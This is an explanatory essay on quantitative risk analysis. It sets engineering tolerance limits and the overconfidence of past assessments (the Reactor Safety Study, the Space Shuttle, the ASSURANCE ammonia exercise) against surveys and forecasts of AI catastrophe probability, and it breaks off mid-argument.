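# Do the lessons of engineering overconfidence apply to probability estimates of AI catastrophe?

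## Tolerance limits, probability estimates and the ranges around them

Quantitative risk analysis means estimating, in numbers, how often a technology will cause accidents and how much harm they will do. Engineers use it for chemical plants, dams, pipelines and nuclear power stations. The analyst lists the ways an installation could fail, estimates how often each failure will happen and how many people it would kill, and adds up the results. Regulators in several countries then compare the total with a tolerance limit, the highest probability of a given harm over a stated period that a regulator or society will accept.

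Researchers and forecasters now estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, roughly meaning a disaster caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control, though the definition varies between estimates. Their figures run from far below one percent to above ninety percent, and some people have proposed tolerance limits for AI too. Engineers have compared probability estimates with tolerance limits for decades, often with uncertainty ranges that were too narrow. The lessons of their experience for AI depend partly on what a range around a probability means, which is not obvious.

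### How a tolerance limit works

The Dutch rules for hazardous installations, for example, set numerical limits. One limit is on individual risk, the probability per year that an average, unprotected person who never leaves a given spot is killed by an accident at the plant. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the formula as the probability of an accident multiplied by the probability that such an accident would kill someone at that spot. For new installations near homes, the limit is one in a million (10⁻⁶) per year.

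A person exposed for a lifetime to the limit of one in a million per year would lose about one day of life expectancy. Dutch traffic kills about forty people per million every year. TU Delft describes a model, developed by a Dutch committee on flood defences, that explains why the limit is so far below the risk of driving. The model starts from 10⁻⁴ per year, about the risk that young men run in traffic, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on how freely people take the risk and how much they benefit from it. Mountain climbers get a factor of 100. People who live beside a factory did not choose the danger and gain nothing from it, so their factor is 0.01, which gives a limit of one in a million per year.

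The other Dutch limit, for society as a whole, caps the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people at 10⁻³/N². *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (Gedeputeerde staten van Zuid-Holland, 2023), the permit policy of the province of South Holland, gives this as ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, a hundred or more at most once in ten million years, and a thousand or more at most once in a billion years. An accident with ten times the deaths therefore has to be a hundred times rarer. If the formula divided by N instead of N², it would only have to be ten times rarer, which TU Delft calls risk neutral. The square expresses an aversion to large accidents, on the view that a thousand deaths in one explosion are worse for a society than a thousand separate deaths on the road.

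Suppose a tank of ammonia will burst on average once in 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ per year), and a burst would kill one in twenty of the people in a nearby street. Each resident's risk is 10⁻⁵ × 0.05, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is half the individual limit, so the tank passes. But if 1,000 people live in the street, a burst would kill about 50 of them at once, and for 50 deaths the societal formula allows only 10⁻³/50², or 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year. The tank fails this limit because it bursts 25 times as often as the formula allows.

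Denmark's environmental agency (Danish EPA, 2009) found that European practice had converged on roughly these values for both individual and societal risk. In the Netherlands, the individual limit is strictly binding, but authorities could always depart from the societal one if they gave reasons, according to Omgevingsweb's *Inhoudelijke veranderingen externe veiligheid* (2020), an overview of a reform of the Dutch rules. South Holland also treats the societal line as a reference value. According to TU Delft, an authority has to justify a plant's societal risk even when it is under the line.

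Britain sorts risks into three zones. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on "tolerable" risk, a term HSE says was new in this setting. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, an operator must reduce a risk in the top zone, where it is intolerable, almost regardless of cost. In the middle zone the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and in the lowest zone following good practice is usually enough. The consultancy Risktec puts the usual boundaries for the public at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ per year, so the one-in-a-million level that is a ceiling for a new Dutch plant is the upper boundary of Britain's lowest zone.

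A limit also needs an agreed method for calculating the number that is compared with it. South Holland prescribes the software. In the Swedish dissertation *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Abrahamsson (2002) observed that the Dutch authorities also fix models and default values, and so take some responsibility for the uncertainty. Abrahamsson thought they put consistent decisions ahead of openness about uncertainty.

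TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that engineers generally state probabilities per year. An estimate of AI catastrophe may instead cover a century or no definite period. One percent over a hundred years is about one in 10,000 per year, but only if the risk stays constant, and there is little reason to expect that when the technology changes so quickly.

### Point estimates, ranges and spreads

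The figure of 10⁻⁵ for the ammonia tank was a point estimate, a single number with no range. A more careful analyst might write "10⁻⁵ per year, and with 90 percent confidence between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴". This is a within-analysis range, the uncertainty that one analyst or team states around its own result. It can change the verdict, because at the top of that range each resident's risk is 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the limit that the tank seemed to meet.

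The between-analyst spread is how far apart the results are when several teams answer the same question. For rare events, analysts usually measure it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Either of these can be wide while the other is narrow. Suppose three teams estimate how often each of two tanks will burst per year, and give 90 percent ranges in brackets:

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
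| Tank 1 | 10⁻⁴ (5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴) | 10⁻⁵ (5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵) | 10⁻⁶ (5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁶) |
| Tank 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³) | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³) |

For tank 1, every team is confident, but their estimates differ by two orders of magnitude. No two of the ranges overlap, so at least two of them miss the true frequency. Well-calibrated teams, whose stated probabilities match actual frequencies, would miss only one time in ten. If their errors were also independent, two or more of the three would miss less than 3 percent of the time. Overconfidence is the likelier explanation, meaning that the teams' ranges are too narrow for the confidence they state.

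The teams' estimates for tank 2 are nearly identical, though each team admits that its own could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Their agreement is weak evidence by itself, because they may all have copied the figure from the same handbook.

Real spreads can be far larger than the one for tank 1. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about threats to civilisation or human survival. Two of these claims, both estimates of the chance that risky influenza research would start a pandemic, differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, although they came from the same simple model.

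### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Risk analysts usually distinguish two sources of uncertainty. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from randomness in the world, such as the weather at the moment a tank bursts, and epistemic when it comes from lack of knowledge. Study can't remove aleatory uncertainty, but it can reduce epistemic uncertainty. An example of the epistemic kind is the fraction of refrigerated ammonia that evaporates when it spills onto water. The analysts in their project assumed values from 8 to 60 percent, and better experiments could determine the right one.

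Lauridsen and colleagues found this division too coarse for their purposes because much of the difference between teams came from choices of database, model and shortcut. They called this operational uncertainty. Even when the knowledge exists, two competent teams may use it differently.

Abrahamsson illustrates the basic distinction with an example from a 1996 paper by Hofer. Somebody throws die A over and over, while die B lies under a cover and nobody has seen which face is up. Most people would give a six a probability of one in six on either die, but the number means different things. For die A, it describes how often sixes come up in a long run of throws. Die B already shows a six or it doesn't, so the number describes how strongly a person who can't see the die should believe that it shows a six.

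Statisticians have long disagreed over these two views of probability, which they call frequentist and Bayesian (or subjective). The Society for Risk Analysis says in its *SRA Glossary* (2020) that nobody can meaningfully define a probability without saying which type they mean.

### A range around a frequency and a range around a one-off probability

Suppose somebody says that the chance of a six on die A is "one in six, but perhaps as high as one in four". The range makes sense because the die may be loaded, and its true chance of a six either falls within the range or doesn't. Throwing the die 600 times would largely settle whether it is loaded, since a fair die should give about 100 sixes and the loaded one about 150.

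A failure frequency works the same way in principle. If tanks of one design burst at a constant frequency f, the probability of no bursts in T tank-years is e^(−fT), which falls to 5 percent when fT reaches 3. A record of T tank-years without a burst therefore makes any frequency above about 3/T hard to believe. Checking a frequency of one in a million per year this way would take three million tank-years without a burst, and nobody has that much data. Abrahamsson remarks that analysts seldom have enough data from the activity they are studying and have to borrow from related ones. So the engineer's range around a very rare failure also rests on judgement, although enough operation would reveal the actual frequency.

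Further operation reveals nothing of the kind about an event that happens once or never. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Even waiting for the outcome teaches little. Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 5 percent chance this century, another gives it 20 percent, and the century passes safely. The first had given that outcome a 95 percent chance and the second 80 percent, so the evidence favours the first by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1.

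Some threats to humanity, such as asteroid impacts, do have a record of past frequencies, and analysts sometimes break an unprecedented event into steps that have precedents. Beard and colleagues report that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, took a similar approach by extrapolating from past AI failures but did not arrive at a probability. AI catastrophe also differs from the covered die because its outcome is not yet settled. People who take a threat more seriously may do more to prevent it, so an estimate can change the probability of a catastrophe.

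A range around a probability of AI catastrophe is second-order, meaning that it is about the probability and not directly about the event. Somebody who says "10 percent, but it could be anywhere from 1 to 19" cannot be giving bounds on a frequency. The range also doesn't change the probability itself. If she spreads her belief evenly between 1 and 19 percent, the average is 10 percent, the same as for somebody who says 10 percent without a range. Such a range can be interpreted in at least two ways.

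A range around a probability can show how far the estimate would move with more evidence. Imagine a forecaster at 10 percent who is waiting for the results of a large experiment on whether AI systems hide their goals. She thinks there is a one in five chance of bad results, which would raise her estimate to 30 percent, and a four in five chance of reassuring results, which would lower it to 5. Her range is therefore 5 to 30 percent. The average of her possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, is still 10 percent (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5), as it must be if her beliefs are consistent.

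The range could also describe how the answer varies across models. A colleague might reach the same 10 percent by weighing three accounts of how AI development could go. He gives 50 percent of his confidence to an account on which the risk is 1 percent, 35 percent to one on which it is 10 percent, and 15 percent to one on which it is 40 percent. His range across models is 1 to 40 percent. But if no evidence likely to arrive in time could distinguish the three accounts, his estimate will not move, and he would have almost no range to report on the evidence interpretation. A range across models can also miss uncertainty about a model's inputs. The two influenza estimates that differed by seven orders of magnitude used the same model, so the gap came entirely from the analysts' inputs.

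### The puzzle and three readings of the lesson

Engineers have often stated ranges that were too narrow, but estimates of AI catastrophe already differ so much that it is unclear what a warning against narrow ranges should change. It could mean that each estimator should put a wider range around their own number, or that people who use the estimates should give weight to the disagreement between experts and not rely on any one of them. It could also mean that regulators should stop comparing single estimates with tolerance limits.

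## How engineering risk assessments were overconfident

All three readings start from the claim that engineers' stated ranges were too narrow. Testing that claim directly requires comparing a stated range with a later measurement of the true value, but engineers almost never get that measurement for rare accidents. In the mid-1970s, the engineers Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known specialists to predict how high a test embankment could rise before the clay under it failed. Each specialist also gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. The clay failed at a height outside all seven ranges.

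If seven specialists were well calibrated and their errors were independent, all seven would miss in only about one of 128 such tests. But these seven were predicting the behaviour of the same bed of clay, presumably from the same soil measurements, so unusual clay would have misled them all. Their result is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than seven independent misses would be.

### The Reactor Safety Study

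Nobody can test a nuclear reactor to destruction in this way, so engineers have to calculate how often one will fail. The best-known attempt is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. It took about 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team. They wanted to know how often the core of an American power reactor would melt, which is the main way a reactor can release a lot of radioactivity. No commercial core had melted in some 200 reactor-years of operation, but that record only made frequencies above about one in 70 per reactor-year (3/200) hard to believe.

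Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the pumps, valves and operator errors that could cause it. Suppose, for illustration, that a pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails once in every hundred times it is needed. That path would melt the core once in a million reactor-years. The team added up the important paths and estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

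The 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, which put the probability of a core melt between one in 100,000 and one in 4,000 per reactor per year. It conceded that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete, but considered it unlikely that the list omitted one that would significantly change the total.

The study was so controversial that in 1977 the Commission appointed a review group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the method of event and fault trees. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its range was too narrow. They called the error bounds in general "greatly understated"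 but offered no range of their own.

One of their examples concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail in a boiling-water reactor. A single rod's failure probability was about 10⁻⁴. If the rods fail independently, the probability for all three is 10⁻⁴ cubed, or 10⁻¹². If instead one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all the rods, it is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these two figures as a lower and an upper bound. They assumed that the true value followed a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and so took the geometric mean:

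√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

With an ordinary bell curve, they would have taken the arithmetic mean, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. They had no evidence for either curve. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", but did not think this calculation affected the final result more than many others did.

The Commission's staff preferred to estimate from experience how often the emergency shutdown system would fail. They counted one failure in 659 reactor-years, found when a test at a German reactor of American design showed that the whole system did not work. If monthly tests find such a fault after two weeks on average, the system is out of action about 6 × 10⁻⁵ of the time. That is four to five times the study's figure, close to the edge of a factor-of-five range.

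Other errors pushed the estimate up. Rasmussen's team did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The team also adopted regulators' usual cautious assumptions. Lewis repeated the group's verdict on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said he thought Rasmussen agreed with it.

Part of the industry did not fully accept the Lewis committee's criticism of the Reactor Safety Study's error bounds. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the study's predictions with reactor experience, reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, found the bounds perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly". The firm Science Applications agreed with Lewis about the range. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimated that the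 study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. If that is right, Rasmussen's team was both overconfident and too pessimistic, and raising its estimate to correct for the overconfidence would have made the estimate less accurate.

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Over the 659 reactor-years counted by the Commission's staff, the study's central figure gives about a 3 percent chance of a core melt, and the top of its range gives about 15 percent. If the true frequency were one-twelfth of the central figure, the chance would have been about 0.3 percent. The accident makes it harder to believe that the study greatly overestimated the frequency, though one accident can't establish what the frequency was.

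### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Space Shuttle Challenger accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on one flight ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and NASA managers gave the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that if the risk were one in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

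NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and about 39 percent if the engineers' had been. However, Feynman gathered many of his figures in interviews after Challenger, so hindsight may have improved the engineers' estimates.

Feynman also had evidence that did not depend on anyone's judgement of the Shuttle. The officer responsible for launch safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the failure rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two such boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and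 that for a manned vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to one or ought to be.

For the main engines he collected four estimates of the chance of failure:

| Who estimated | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
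| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Not all engineers were cautious. Those who worked for the manufacturer estimated a chance of failure about 30 times lower than those at Marshall did. Feynman noted that the engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, with only three failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission runs each engine for 500 seconds, he put the chance of a surprise at one in 500 per engine per mission. This estimate didn't include known but unfixed faults.

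The Shuttle figures were point estimates, so they had no range that could be too narrow. Even if the managers had added a factor of five in each direction, as Rasmussen's team did, the top of their range would have been one in 20,000, still about 300 times lower than the actual rate of loss.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Each of these assessments was an unusual study of an unusual machine, but routine analyses by experienced teams differed just as much when several teams assessed the same plant. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) mentions a European exercise from 1988 to 1990 in which 11 teams reached very different results, but nobody could explain the differences in enough detail. The European Commission then part-funded a second exercise, also called ASSURANCE, to find the reasons. It ran from 1998 to 2001, and Lauridsen and colleagues wrote its final report.

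Seven teams analysed an ammonia store with one refrigerated tank of 15,000 tonnes and ten smaller pressurised ones. The teams included Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the Dutch research institute TNO and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. All of them received the same documents, visited the site and could question its staff. Six teams calculated how often each accident on a shared list would happen. The seventh took a deterministic approach, counting how many independent failures it would take to cause each accident.

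In the first round, the six calculated frequencies differed by up to four orders of magnitude for the same accident. Some of the difference came from misunderstanding. For the rupture of one pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and some assumed the pipe was in use all year while another assumed 20 hours. The organisers fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, then asked the teams to recalculate. The table gives the lowest and highest frequency per year in each round, with the ratio between them in brackets.

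| Accident | First round | With common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ (20,000) | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ (6) |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ (100) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ (50) |
| Failure of the ship loading arm | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ (1,400) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.0 × 10⁻³ (600) |
| Failure of the truck loading arm | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ (25,000) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ (14,000) |
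| Rupture of a truck's tank | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ (150) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ (3,100) |

The teams had disagreed about the pipe almost entirely because they interpreted the question differently. Most of the other ranges also shrank, to one or two orders of magnitude. The range for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate about 600-fold between the rounds.

The estimates still differed most for the truck loading arm, the jointed pipe through which a truck transfers its ammonia. At ten deliveries a year, the highest estimate means one failure in about 5,000 deliveries and the lowest means one in about 67 million. The team with the highest estimate had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves off by accident, a flange (the joint between two pipes) is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Failure data existed only for the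 first, so the team had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. Without this team, the estimates differ by a factor of 40.

Lauridsen and colleagues call the high estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and they may be right. But people do make bad connections and drive off too early, and nobody in the project knew the true frequency.

The six teams did largely agree about which accidents were likely. They were nearly unanimous on the most probable ones and in full agreement on the least probable, if frequencies of the same order of magnitude count as ties. The deterministic team, which counted barriers without considering how strong each one was, came close to the reverse order. It ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, because one or two failures could cause it, while the other six teams ranked it among the least likely. The six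 teams ranked the ship loading arm among the most likely, and the deterministic team ranked it among the least likely.

The differences would have mattered a good deal to a planner. Under the Dutch limit of one in a million per year for new plants, the zone without houses would have had an average radius of 820 metres according to one team and 1,676 metres according to another. Estimates of societal risk varied more. At a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, the Dutch limit allows ten people to be affected by a single accident. The teams' estimates at that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000 people, or from 20 to 200 without the team that gave the high loading-arm figure.

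All the teams that calculated societal risk therefore put the site above the limit, despite a hundredfold difference in their results. They agreed largely because of how the exercise was designed. To keep the plant anonymous, the organisers had invented its surroundings, and they had placed far more people near it than any European country would allow. Even the most favourable result was four times over the limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year for 20 people, and the least favourable was 40,000 times over. If fewer people had lived nearby, some teams could have passed the plant while others failed it.

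The ASSURANCE results show how much the teams' estimates differed, but not how confident each team was. An earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, which Aniello Amendola described in 1986, compared the two. Lauridsen and colleagues, who include Amendola, report that each team's own error range was significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' point estimates. The same was true of tank 1 in the invented example earlier, where three confident teams could not all be right. This test for overconfidence doesn't require knowing the true value, so it is one of the few that also work for events that have never happened.

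### Four causes of error

The direction of the error is easiest to predict when analysts omit failure modes. The probability of a core melt is roughly the sum of the probabilities of the paths that lead to one, so any omitted path makes the total too low. Lewis and colleagues doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They also thought it impossible in principle to list every path. Some of them guessed that the missing paths would multiply the risk by a small number at most, because several hundred reactor-years of operation had revealed few precursors of accidents that the study left out. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could have much confidence in such a total for so complex a machine.

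A wrong model can overestimate or underestimate risk, and an uncertainty range calculated within the model will not include that error. Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to about a hundred, without adding any uncertainty for the extrapolation. One of the two had a system that automatically shut off its pumps, which made a core melt after a failed shutdown ten times less likely, but many other reactors lacked this system.

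Feynman found a worse case in the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the Shuttle's boosters. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. NASA predicted erosion with a curve fitted to data. Some measurements were twice as high as the curve and others half as high, so even without any other error, the next ring could easily have eroded twice as much as predicted.

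When analysts share thin data, they can agree with one another, which hides their errors. When the ASSURANCE teams recalculated the frequency of a major leak from the pipe that fed the store, three of the six gave exactly 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ per year. A generic rate of 10⁻⁷ per metre per year gives the same number, after rounding, for ten metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year. The three teams therefore seem to have used the same generic rate, so their agreement is hardly any evidence of how often this pipe would leak. Analysts can also disagree when they share a source. Two teams used the same source for the refrigerated tank but chose values that differed by a factor of 50, apparently because they understood the tank's outer wall differently. In the Reactor Safety Study, the more common problem was too little data. Lewis and colleagues found that the study based whole probability distributions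 on a few data points and used failure rates from ordinary industry that might not hold in the extreme conditions of a reactor accident.

The last cause of overconfidence is that the people estimating a risk can have an interest in a low number. Feynman concluded that NASA's managers exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for the public or for themselves. He also showed how standards had slipped. Aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA found cracks in many blades of the engines' fuel pumps, and set the permitted running time at the point where the earliest cracks had appeared. Challenger was due to fly with an engine close to that limit. NASA's defenders argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

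The effect of such an interest on the reactor study is less clear. The Atomic Energy Commission, which began the study, was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and Lewis and colleagues complained of the regulatory staff's "stubborn defense" of the control-rod calculation. But they also found cautious assumptions throughout the study, which an analyst who only wanted a low number would have removed.

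Engineers remember these cases largely because something failed or caused a public dispute, and nobody has counted the assessments that turned out well. Some assessments overestimate the hazard, as earthquake hazard studies appear to. The record shows that engineers' ranges can be far too narrow, but not how often, and it doesn't support a general rule that the true risk is higher than the estimate.

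### The number of analyses

Engineering ranges look narrow beside the disagreement about AI partly because people did fewer analyses of engineering risks. The Reactor Safety Study took 70 person-years of work, and the public saw a single figure with a factor of five on either side. Earlier estimates of reactor accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, and two later American seismic hazard studies of the same nuclear sites also disagreed widely. A forecaster can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe in a few minutes, and many people have done so.

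The distance between the lowest and highest estimates grows with the number of estimates, even if nobody becomes less certain. Suppose that analysts' results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. A single analysis shows no spread. Two analyses differ on average by 1.1 orders of magnitude, the extremes of seven by 2.7, and the extremes of a hundred by 5.0. A regulator who commissions a hundred studies would therefore get a very different impression of how much is known than one who commissions a single study, although the state of knowledge is the same.

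The factor of five in the Reactor Safety Study should therefore be compared with the range that one AI forecaster puts around their own estimate, and the disagreement between AI forecasters with the ASSURANCE results, where experienced teams with the same documents differed by factors of six to 14,000. Wide disagreement about AI does not show that individual forecasters have avoided the engineers' mistake, because each may still be far too sure of their own estimate, as the teams in Amendola's exercise were.

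## Where the spread in AI catastrophe estimates comes from

The best-known estimates of AI catastrophe come from individuals, who rarely estimate the same thing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has declined to give a number but considers AI less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit Earth about once in 100 million years, which suggests a probability below one in a million per century. At the other extreme, Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2024 that general AI is almost 100 percent certain to destroy human civilisation eventually. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with methods similar to today's would kill everyone on Earth.

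LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates appear to differ by about six orders of magnitude, but Yampolskiy sets no date for his. Yudkowsky's claim is conditional, so someone could agree with it but still give a low probability of catastrophe because they expect governments to prevent superintelligence. Measuring how much people actually disagree requires asking many of them the same question.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

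In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. Some were experts in these fields, and the others were superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments on short-range questions. They made individual forecasts, refined them in teams and explained their reasoning, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

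Rose Hadshar's overview, written with the institute, gives the median estimates for AI. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| The same: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
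| The same: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100, which the institute defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, was eight times the superforecasters'. Individual estimates varied far more, and the middle 90 percent across experts and superforecasters ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. Most of the disagreement is therefore within the two groups rather than between them.

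Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The fifth who did this best gave lower estimates of AI extinction by 2100, with medians of 0.24 percent among the experts and 0.088 percent among the superforecasters. The best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Those who predicted best may have better judgement generally, or they may just know the other participants better. Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had often discussed forecasts with one another.

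The forecasters last changed these figures on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

### Newer surveys

A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may change their own. For each AI risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause over the next five years.

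If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts on average gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and 21 percent from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12 percent. The experts gave 18 of the study's 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under present practice. These percentages can't simply be added up, because one disaster could count under several risks.

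The experts disagreed most about the tails of the severity distribution. They typically expected "substantial" harm, which for physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, but differed sharply in how many points they put on catastrophe. They also disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, than about risks like cybercrime. This disagreement complicates comparing the results with a tolerance limit for disasters, since the limit applies to the part of the distribution on which the experts agree least.

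The Forecasting Research Institute has also started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth round, which asked how likely a catastrophe is to kill more than 10 percent of the world's population, both from any cause and directly from AI. The XPT used the same death toll. Repeating a question makes it easier to tell whether people have changed their minds or are answering a different question.

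### Definition, horizon and condition

Saeri and colleagues' figure of 21.5 percent by 2030 is about 60 times the XPT experts' 0.35 percent for the same year. But the two studies define catastrophe differently, as Saeri and colleagues note. Their threshold is a million deaths, 100 billion dollars of damage (less than Hurricane Katrina caused), or comparable harm to things like democracy, while the XPT's was about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also surveyed different experts, after three more years of AI progress, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

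The XPT gives a cleaner measure of how much the definition matters, because the same people gave estimates for two definitions. The experts' median probability by 2100 was four times as high for the death of a tenth of humanity as for near-extinction, and the superforecasters' was almost six times as high. These differences are modest compared with the range between individuals.

The time horizon matters more. The experts' median for extinction is 150 times higher for 2100 than for 2030, and the superforecasters' is 3,800 times higher. An estimate for 2100 has to be at least as high as one for 2030, since it includes the years up to 2030, but it doesn't have to be that much higher. The horizon also affects how far apart the two groups seem. The experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, but the gap in percentage points grows from 0.02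 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. Both measures are correct, so a writer can make the disagreement look larger or smaller by choosing between them.

Other estimates assume that somebody builds advanced AI. If a catastrophe requires advanced AI, its probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe, given advanced AI)

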